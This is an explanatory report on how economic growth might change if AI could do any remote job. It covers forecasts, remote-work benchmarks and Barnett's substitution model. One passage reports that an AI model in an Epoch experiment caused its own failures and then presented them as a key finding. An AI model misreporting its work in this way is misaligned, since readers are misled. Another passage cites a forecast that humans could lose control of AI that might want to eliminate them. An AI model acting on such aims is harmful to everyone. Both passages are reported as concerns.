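# Economic growth and stability if AI can do any remote job

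## What the question assumes and the three outcomes it compares

Remote work is work a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Programmers, accountants and lawyers do a lot of it, while nurses, cooks and roofers do very little. Economists and AI researchers have argued for several years about what would follow if AI could do all of it as well as a competent human. Some expect the economy to grow slightly faster than it does today. Others expect it to double every few years, and some worry less about the growth rate than about the accompanying risk of a financial crisis, human extinction, or the loss of human control over society.

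Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is near the bottom of that range. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, and estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He also estimates that AI will add 1.1 to 1.6% to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, over the decade, or about 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Economic Policy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that Goldman Sachs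 expects 1.5 points a year for the United States, and that the McKinsey Global Institute expects 1.5 to 3.4 points from AI and other automation together. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has published scenarios in which GDP growth reaches 18% a year.

These figures are less comparable than they look. Some describe the US and others the world, but AI Frontiers applied them all to US GDP to draw one chart. The commentary also gives the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, but this compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. When both are annual rates, the gap is more than 200-fold.

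A bigger problem is that the forecasters disagree about both what AI will be able to do and how the economy would respond. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu expects AI to master "easy" tasks, which have a clear measure of success, but to contribute little to "hard" ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. On that view, AI would affect only about 5% of output. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuum and expects AI to keep progressing to harder tasks. Assuming that AI can do any remote job sets aside most of this disagreement about capabilities and leaves the economic question of how fast output can grow and what would hold it back.

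### The drop-in remote worker

The question covers only remote jobs because robotics has lagged behind other areas of AI. Barnett, who studied the question for Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that AI has made great progress on language and vision, while a robot able to clean an ordinary house still looks years away. AI might therefore automate a large share of knowledge work well before it can do physical jobs. In this report, "remote-capable AI" means AI that can do any remote job as well as a competent human. AI systems of late 2026 can do parts of many such jobs, but they cannot do every one from start to finish.

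In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. This would be a software agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages its colleagues, uses the company's programs, and works alone for weeks to finish a project. He thought the chatbots of the time fell short because they knew nothing about the particular employer, could not work on one problem for longer than a few minutes, and could not operate a computer as a person does.

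His economic claim was that a firm has to redesign its workflows around the gaps in a half-capable system to get value from it, which is slow and tedious, whereas a drop-in worker would fit into an existing job. Firms might therefore still be working out how to use the weaker systems when the stronger one arrived, and the economic effect could come in something like a jump.

Aschenbrenner equated this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as the automation of "all jobs that could be done remotely". He called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible", but allowed that robotics might take longer and that regulation could slow the rollout in medicine and law. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed far more scrutiny. For growth, the jump matters more than its date. If Aschenbrenner is right about the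 jump, the economy's slow use of today's AI is weak evidence of how it would use AI that could do any remote job.

AI forecasters were already using remote jobs as a benchmark, since they are easier to define than "general intelligence". In *AI Timelines*, Habryka (2023) asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI 40. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for full automation of remote work at about 20 years and gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

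### Three meanings of "can do"

Much confusion in this debate arises because "AI can do a job" may mean three things. AI might be able to do the job in principle, meaning that some system produces acceptable work at some price. It might do the job competitively, as cheaply and reliably as the person who holds it. Or it might actually be deployed, meaning that employers have handed the work over to it. The 2023 yardstick concerns ability in principle, but AI affects GDP only when it is deployed.

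Erdil's argument shows that AI may be able to do a job in principle long before it can do so at a competitive cost. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he writes, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the multi-step research that AI agents had begun to do by 2025. He infers that AI doing all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. By his figures, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, against some 10¹⁵ for one brain, so their computing power equalled that of about four million brains. The stock of chips has grown a lot since, and any estimate for the brain is rough, but an AI that could do every remote job might still do only a small part of the world's remote work for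 some years, because there would be too few chips to run it on.

Deploying AI takes further time after its cost becomes competitive. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, calls this delay the diffusion gap, and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being needed in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He shortens that figure because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC makers' did at the same stage, and because AI could do much of its own installation and staff training. He regards regulation as the main reason the gap might exceed ten years. These are one careful writer's guesses, but they show that a person can expect AI capable of remote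 work soon and still expect its economic effects to take a decade or more.

### How much of the economy is remote

The standard estimate of the share of jobs that can be done remotely dates from the pandemic. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified nearly 1,000 occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database built on surveys of workers. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions. For example, they excluded occupations whose workers spend most of their time walking or wear protective equipment, and those where dealing directly with the public is very important. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs. Those jobs pay better than average and account for about 46% of all wages. Barnett counted individual tasks instead of whole jobs and got 34%.

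The variation between occupations is wide:

| Occupation group | Share of jobs that people could do at home |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% |
| Education and libraries | 98% |
| Law | 97% |
| Management | 87% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% |
| Sales | 28% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5% |
| Construction | 0% |

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because their rules exclude only jobs that are impossible to do from home, not those that are merely difficult to do there. Schoolteachers are the main example, and leaving them out lowers the share of jobs by about six points. The method also produces some odd results, such as classifying childcare work as possible from home but not travel agents' work. A video lesson that was good enough for a lockdown may not be as good as a classroom lesson, which is the standard that remote-capable AI has to meet.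 The premise also covers fewer jobs outside rich countries, and the share of remote jobs may be only half as large in economies with income per head below a third of the US level.

Erdil converts the wage figure into dollars. Wages and other labour income make up around 60% of US GDP, and 46% of that is about 28% of GDP, or $7.4 trillion a year. If AI halved the cost of all this work, Acemoglu's multiplication, known as Hulten's theorem, would give a productivity gain of about 14%, or 1.3% a year over a decade. This is a rough illustration, because the theorem is only reliable for small changes. The gain is still about twenty times Acemoglu's own estimate, but far below 30% a year. Forecasters who expect much faster growth must be assuming something the multiplication leaves out, such as AI workers far more numerous than the people they replace, or AI that speeds up research.

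### Tasks, substitutes and bottlenecks

A job is a bundle of activities, called tasks. Automation usually proceeds task by task, so AI may draft a lawyer's contracts long before it can do the rest of her job. A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs, such as labour and machines, or remote and in-person work.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another, and so affects how much output rises when one input becomes abundant. Epoch AI gives two historical examples. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, but its share shrank as machines took over the work, and it is now 1 to 2% of US GDP. People did not want unlimited food, so further gains in farming became less and less valuable. In industrialising Britain, by contrast, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth far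 cheaper to produce, and the textile industry grew into a key part of the economy. Remote work would resemble farming if σ is below 1 and textiles if it is above 1.

The effect on output depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily remote and in-person work can replace each other. If the two count equally and AI multiplies remote work by a hundred, the formula economists most often use for this gives about a thirtyfold rise in output when σ is 2 and a tenfold rise when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, output not quite doubles, and no further amount of remote work can push it past double. In-person work is then a bottleneck, or weak link, meaning a task that nobody has automated, that nothing else can easily replace, and that therefore limits total output.

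A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which the economy grows at its old pace from a higher base. According to AI Frontiers, the sceptics think electrification and computers worked roughly like this. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The usual argument that AI would have a growth effect is that it could produce ideas as well as goods, so the number of researchers would depend on computing power rather than population.

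They can be hard to tell apart in the short run. If a one-time doubling of output from remote-capable AI took twenty years, it would add about 3.5% a year, which would feel like a long boom. If it took three years, output would grow 26% a year before growth returned to normal.

### Growth rates and the three outcomes

Doubling times show the speed of compounding more clearly than annual percentages do. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

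| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size of economy after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times today's |
| 4% | about 18 years | 1.5 times |
| 10% | about 7 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 14 times |

US growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1947, according to MIT. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30% would expand nearly ten-thousandfold, if it could sustain that rate for so long.

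The *moderate path* is growth above the recent trend but within historical experience, with institutions intact. The Goldman Sachs forecast belongs here. Growth of 4% for decades would be a bigger change than it sounds, but it would also belong here.

*Explosive growth* means growth of world output above 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it slightly more loosely, as growth ten times faster than is typical in today's most advanced economies, and gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century. It also warns against confidence in that estimate, because predicting explosive growth requires applying economic models well beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

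*Catastrophe* covers human extinction, lasting loss of human control over society, and economic or political collapse. These have different causes and require different evidence. For example, a credit crisis caused by mass unemployment has little in common with an AI acting to eliminate people.

The three outcomes do not cover every possibility. An economy that grows tenfold in a decade grows 26% a year, which is just below the usual threshold for explosive growth but far above moderate growth. The outcomes also overlap, because the same growth rate is possible no matter who controls the output. In the scenario Alexander finds most likely, GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and at around the same time humans lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs in that position would want to eliminate humans.

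The forecasts differ mainly because they make different assumptions about seven things: what share of tasks AI can take over, how easily those tasks can substitute for the ones it can't, whether it automates research, how much computing power is available to run it, whether machines can also do physical work, how fast firms and regulators adopt it, and whether people stay in control of it.

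## How much remote work AI can do now: the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's own tasks

The most direct way to test whether AI can do remote work is to give it projects that clients have already paid people to do. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, published a benchmark that does this, the Remote Labor Index (RLI). They collected 240 finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. For each project, an AI agent (a model that can operate software and take many steps on its own) receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the freelancer delivered.

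In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the freelancers needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. The median price was $200, and the projects were worth $143,991 in total. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the ten public projects. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Another spent 30 hours arranging *Singing in the Rain* for a particular list of instruments.

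Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In the original method, three evaluators vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A nearly finished project counts as a failure. That is the right standard for judging whether the client could do without the freelancer, but it can hide progress. Scale AI also ranks the AI deliverables against one another, and newer models were already ranking higher while automation rates were near zero.

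The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need physical labour or direct contact with clients (such as customer service or tutoring), and projects whose success takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. It includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

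This selection could bias the result in either direction. Models are generally weaker with images and video than with text, so they would probably do better on a typical sample of office work. But much remote work in fields such as teaching and law consists of dealing with other people, which the index omits. Epoch AI grades the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page, so it has neither verified the benchmark nor found it flawed.

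### From 2.5% to 41% in about a year

In the first round the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* values that work at $1,720, about 1.2% of the total, so the projects Manus completed were cheaper than average. Agents did best at work such as sound effects, logos and short reports. About 46% of the failed submissions were below professional quality, and 36% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or missing files. In one jewellery project, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and submitted two new images of rings that did not match each other.

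Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Model | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
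| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center had first put Fable 5 at 16.1%, based on 218 projects, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported. If the model had failed all of the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Because there were so few successes, another sample of similar projects could easily have given Fable 5 anything from 11 to 21%. The November figures come from Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, who took them from the comparisons Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2. They deserve more caution than the July results because Anthropic makes the model.

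Part of the rise is due to better test conditions. Agents in the first round had a budget of $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that they also had a one-hour limit and little preinstalled software. By July the developers gave each model up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. They had also changed the software that connects a model to its tools (the scaffold) and added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

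An employer would also use the best set-up available, so the July scores are a better guide to what AI could do in July than the first-round scores were to what it could do in October 2025. Comparing the two rounds therefore overstates how fast the models themselves improved. The $150 budget is a cap, not the average spend, but it is close enough to the median price of $200 to suggest that using Fable 5 would save little on many of the projects.

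Evaluating the work by hand is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it to match the human verdicts on four earlier models. On newer models it passed far too many projects, 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which is two to three times the human figures, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order. A judge has to open a 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents do badly. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed. Absolute scores on any benchmark that relies on an AI judge could be too high for the same reason.

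The Center also found, surprisingly, that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer to complete. Models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Some forecasters extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete. The Center accepts this approach for particular fields such as coding, but it does not fit the RLI's mix of work. An AI that could finish a month-long programming project might still fail at an afternoon's work in another field.

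### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

A freelance project usually comes with a brief that an outsider can follow, whereas employees have to know much more about their organisation. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, researcher Anson Ho tested whether agents could cope with this by giving them a selection of his own tasks. The agents failed them all, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

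Epoch then expanded the idea into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 report, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers scored the results against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

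*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It still counts every task as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. Under the RLI's pass-or-fail scoring, the models would have scored zero.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This mistake seems more worrying than the cluttered chart, which anyone can see, because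 a reader would have to check the experiment's settings to discover that the conclusion was wrong.

Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, the evaluation's average score will understate their progress.

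*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models again in November, including these two new releases. None met the employee standard, although the two lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The sample was small, with only a handful of tasks from one research institute, and the institute's staff set the standard themselves. Even so, Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects evidently does not mean that it can do two-fifths of an employee's work unsupervised.

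### Why scores on GDPval are so much higher

AI does much better on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval than on the RLI. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and say which they prefer. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of these comparisons, when the best RLI score was about 4%. OpenAI has since moved to an internal second version of the test, which appears in its launch charts for GPT-6.2, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Newer models would presumably beat 74% on the original.

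It is tempting to put the gap down to length, since GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours and RLI projects average 29. But Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, which are the shortest of all and fall in between:

| Benchmark | Average human time | Material the AI receives | Main output | Best score, February 2026 |
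|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what it needs | Documents and spreadsheets | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than it needs | Text | 30% |
| RLI | 29 hours | Only what it needs | Images, video, audio, 3D models | 4% |

Two other differences probably matter more. A GDPval prompt contains the details of the assignment, whereas an APEX agent has to find the relevant files among duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. GDPval tasks also mostly require text and office files, which models handle better than the multimedia in the RLI. The comparison is imperfect because APEX-Agents uses tasks deliberately made hard for AI, and an AI judge grades the work.

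A short task may still be easier if it has fewer requirements to get wrong. If a model met each requirement 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete a task with five requirements without a mistake 77% of the time, and one with twenty 36% of the time. The RLI result suggests that hours of human work are a poor measure of how many requirements a task has. For example, a detailed picture takes a person a long time to draw, but a model may produce it in one step.

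More recent tests support the idea that finding the right information is a large part of the difficulty. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in eleven fields including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, arguing that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few valuable areas. In one GDPx finance task, the model has to find the facts about a company buyout in about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model at launch completed 12% of the work, and nearly all models scored zero in finance and law. But SemiAnalysis chose demanding specialist work, so these scores probably understate how well AI would do in an ordinary office.

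Google DeepMind's new benchmark has 200 tasks that combine text with drawings, scans and spreadsheets, such as checking whether the doors and windows on a building's floor plans match its elevations. Fable 5.2 leads with 56.6%. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026) notes that this is the weighted share of the harder requirements it met, not the share of projects it finished without errors.

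### Why a perfect score would not automate whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI would not show that AI could replace the people who do this work. In all three, the AI gets one fixed prompt and submits one set of outputs. Real clients often discover what they want by seeing and criticizing a draft, and employees also have to keep track of the company's policies, its strategy and several other projects. The benchmark writers have removed most of this feedback and context, along with private data.

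They expect AI with perfect scores to change jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

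This objection is a good reason not to read the RLI as a count of replaceable workers, but it is less reassuring about employment. Firms can reorganise a job so that one person writes the briefs and checks the results. If that took a fifth of the time the whole job used to take, one person could do the work of five. AI could then have large economic effects even if it couldn't do every remote job, though the remaining human work would limit those effects.

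### What has happened to demand for freelancers

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, offers some evidence of how clients on Upwork are responding to AI. It found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelancers, so both have an interest in AI and freelancers working well together.

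Upwork (2026) published more mixed figures in July. New contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, but earnings per contract fell 13%. Freelancers doing more complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand fell about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became a better one. Clients now seem to treat freelancers as more interchangeable.

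The UCLA data end when the best agents could complete only about 4% of RLI projects. Clients evidently change whom they hire and what they pay before AI can finish whole projects, presumably because they can use it for parts of the work. Freelance demand is therefore a poor test of whether AI can do any remote job, and the same caution applies to data on firms' adoption of AI and on employment.

### When AI could meet the premise

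The best RLI score has doubled about every three months, but Hinchcliffe warns against projecting this forward, since a score with a maximum of 100% cannot keep doubling. An S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top, is a more reasonable guess. Such a curve drawn through the scores of October 2025 and November 2026 reaches 90% around August 2027 and 99% in the spring of 2028. This is a crude calculation from only two scores, which were obtained under different test conditions, and one of them is a vendor's figure. The last few per cent may take longer than the curve implies if they consist of the odd tasks on which models have made little progress.

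Those dates are much earlier than Erdil's median of about 20 years, but the two are compatible because he was forecasting the automation of whole jobs and the RLI covers self-contained projects. The delay between automating projects and automating whole jobs should be short if models can learn to deal with clients and understand an organisation as they learned to code, but longer if those skills depend on months of experience in a particular workplace.

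Epoch's reports come closer to measuring this than the RLI does, but two rounds a month apart are too few to establish a trend. A more informative test would put an agent in an ordinary job for several months, with colleagues who change their minds and clients who complain, and compare its work with a new employee's.

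## Barnett's estimate: automating remote tasks and leaving the rest to people

AI could have a large economic effect even if it took over only some of the tasks within jobs. In 2025 Matthew Barnett estimated for Epoch AI how US output would change if AI did every remote task and people kept doing everything else. Output doubles in his most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in the one he considers more likely.

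The calculation is simple enough to redo by hand. Its inputs are the share of work that is remote, the number of AI workers, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. Most of the disagreement is about σ.

### How much of the work is remote

Barnett gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the description of each job task in the O*NET database and had it judge whether a person could do the task remotely. He checked a small random sample of the labels himself, and they seemed accurate. By this count, 34% of US job tasks can be done remotely.

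Far fewer whole occupations can be done remotely. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three are all remote in 18%. Both figures are well below the 37% of jobs that Dingel and Neiman classified as possible from home. Barnett suggests that the counts differ because Dingel and Neiman asked what people could do from home in a pandemic, when customers accept a lower standard, while he asked what an AI with control of a computer might soon do.

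The gap between 34% and 13% means that remote tasks are often part of jobs that also require someone to be present. For example, a site engineer does calculations at a desk and then goes to look at the foundations. AI could take over the calculations, but the firm would still need the engineer for the site visits.

Barnett uses the 34% as remote work's share of the economy, which treats every task as equally valuable. That probably understates the share, which is about 46% when measured by wages.

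### The formula and its ceiling

To get from tasks to output, Barnett uses the standard formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = A × [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is total output.
- R is the amount of remote work and N the amount of in-person work.
- α (alpha) is the weight on remote work, here 0.34.
- ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, through σ = 1/(1 − ρ).
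- A stands for technology, which Barnett keeps fixed.

If Y, R, N and A all equal 1 today, the results are multiples of today's output. An AI that does a remote worker's tasks counts as one more remote worker, so automation greatly increases R in the formula. Barnett considers increases of 100 to 1,000 times, which would require tens of billions of AI workers.

His pessimistic value for σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The formula then reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N). If R rises to 1,000 and N stays at 1, the first term in the brackets shrinks from 0.34 to 0.00034 and the second stays at 0.66. Output is 1 ÷ 0.66034, or about 1.5 times today's. A million times as much remote work would hardly raise output further, because output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.52 times today's, while N stays at 1.

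Output has a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below 1. The ceiling drops sharply as σ falls, from 42 times today's output when σ is 0.9 to about 5 times when it is 0.8 and 1.15 times when it is 0.25. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and output keeps rising as long as the amount of remote work does.

Remote workers displaced by AI can raise the ceiling by taking in-person jobs, and Barnett assumes that about half of them do. If remote workers make up 34% of the workforce, this adds 17% of the workforce to the 66% already working in person, which increases N by about a quarter. At σ = 0.5, output then reaches 1.9 times today's level, which is the "doubling" in his conservative scenario.

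| σ | Output if remote work rises 100-fold | Output if it rises 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold, and half of displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times today's | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 4.8 times | 10 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 240 times | 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 300 times | 300 times |

Choosing a σ of 4 or 10 makes little difference, since even perfect substitution would give only about 340 times today's output. Whether σ is above or below 1 matters much more. When it is well above 1, the movement of displaced workers also stops mattering, because in-person work no longer limits output.

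Over ten years, a doubling of the economy means growth of about 7% a year, a tenfold rise means about 26%, and a 300-fold rise means about 77%. Barnett thinks a tenfold expansion is probable, but says only that a hundredfold one "does not seem out of the question". Evidently, and it seems wisely, he doesn't take his formula's results at face value.

If output rose 300-fold with no more in-person workers than today, each unit of output would use a three-hundredth as much in-person labour. Nearly all the extra output would have to be things like software, design, advice and entertainment, and people would have to go on valuing more of them. The formula also leaves out land, energy and buildings, and it ignores the need to build data centres for the AI workers. By Barnett's figures, ten billion AI workers would need the equivalent of roughly 250 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023)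 running at maximum efficiency, which he thought the world could have in the early 2030s. The supply of AI workers matters less if σ is low. At 0.5, a tenfold increase in remote work takes output to 1.44 times today's, most of the way to the ceiling of 1.52.

### Evidence from the pandemic

Nobody has measured σ between remote and in-person work directly, so Barnett looks for indirect evidence. His main source is the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work. GDP fell 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. This was less than many economists had predicted, and millions of people had stopped working altogether in the same months. Barnett thinks the switch to remote work by itself might have had almost no effect on GDP.

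An example shows why he takes this as evidence of a high σ. Suppose that 7% of work was remote before the pandemic and another 33% then moved online, so that in-person work shrank from 93% to 60% of all work. The CES formula predicts that output would fall by about 31% if σ is 0.5, 25% if it is 1, and 4% if it is 10. The actual fall was much closer to 4%. When Barnett fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got a σ of 12.9, but he warns against relying on the exact number.

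He also mentions a standard theory that cities are productive because people benefit from working face to face. On that theory, sending so many of them home should have made productivity fall dramatically, but it did not.

But most people who went home during the pandemic kept doing the same tasks as before. An accountant who moves from an office to her kitchen table is doing work that could have been remote all along. The illustration above counts her move as a loss of in-person work and a gain in remote work, even though the mix of tasks in the economy has not changed. If most of the shift was like this, the pandemic provides very little evidence about σ.

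Barnett anticipates this objection. He accepts that the economy may have coped because a large share of tasks could already be done remotely, but he argues that the conclusion would be the same because AI could then take over a larger share of the economy. That holds for a doubling of output, but a tenfold rise would take a high σ. At σ = 0.5, if no workers move, remote work would have to make up half of the economy for the ceiling to reach twice today's output, and 90% for it to reach ten times.

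A critic pointed out in a reply to Barnett that the pandemic data have a further bias, because the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move. Their smooth transfer does not show that the economy could manage with relatively few nurses or electricians, most of whom kept working in person. Barnett partly allows for this by claiming a high σ only for "a large share of tasks", perhaps more than a third, but his optimistic scenario applies a σ of 10 to the whole economy.

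The same critic argues that government stimulus propped up output in 2020 and so made σ look higher than it was. This point seems weaker, because stimulus payments can keep people spending but can't produce goods that nobody is available to make. If a lack of in-person work had been the main constraint on the economy, the extra money would mostly have raised prices. Barnett discusses a different problem with the GDP figures, which may have missed a fall in the quality of some services, as when doctors saw patients by video.

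### Evidence from other pairs of inputs

Barnett next borrows an elasticity that economists have already estimated. Remote jobs tend to need a college education, so he uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lay between 1 and 3. It also found that studies with low estimates were more likely to be published, which suggests a true value of about 4.

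This evidence is independent of the pandemic, but skill is only a loose stand-in for whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons and dentists, for example, are highly skilled but have to be present. The estimates also come from economies in which the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers changed gradually, and the data did not include anything close to a thousandfold increase in one kind of work.

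Barnett bases his lower bound on food and all other goods, which are very poor substitutes for each other. A starving person has little use for a refrigerator. Still, people buy better food as they get richer, and economists often set the elasticity of substitution between food and other goods at around 0.5. Barnett considers that value pessimistic for remote and in-person work.

However, the true value could be lower than 0.5. Barnett took that number from research on inflation policy in poor countries, where it was closer to an assumption than an estimate. Economists who study how easily US industries can replace one purchased input with another often find values near zero. A car maker short of tyres, for example, can't make up for it with more windscreens.

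Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use Barnett's lower bound as a main assumption in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from AI company Anthropic's research institute. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Their σ covers all tasks, including AI and human performances of the same task, so it is not quite the same quantity as Barnett's. Still, it is hard to call 0.5 extremely pessimistic when economists who take transformative AI seriously use it even in their most extreme scenario.

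Low estimates have a weakness too, because they tend to measure how firms respond within a few years, with their existing buildings, products and ways of working. Over a decade or two, a firm can redesign all of these to use more of whatever has become cheap, as retailers did when they replaced shops with websites and warehouses. The long-run σ between remote and in-person work may therefore be higher than short-run estimates, though not necessarily above 1.

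### Why σ could fall as AI spreads

Even if Barnett is right that σ is about 10 today, it might not be 10 when there is a thousand times as much remote work. A measured elasticity describes small changes around the current state of the economy, but the CES formula assumes that the same value holds however much remote work there is.

Economic theory gives no reason to expect this. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) treat an economy's production function as the result of many producers buying from and selling to one another. The overall σ is then a kind of average across producers and consumers. That average can change as some industries expand and others shrink, even if no firm becomes more or less flexible.

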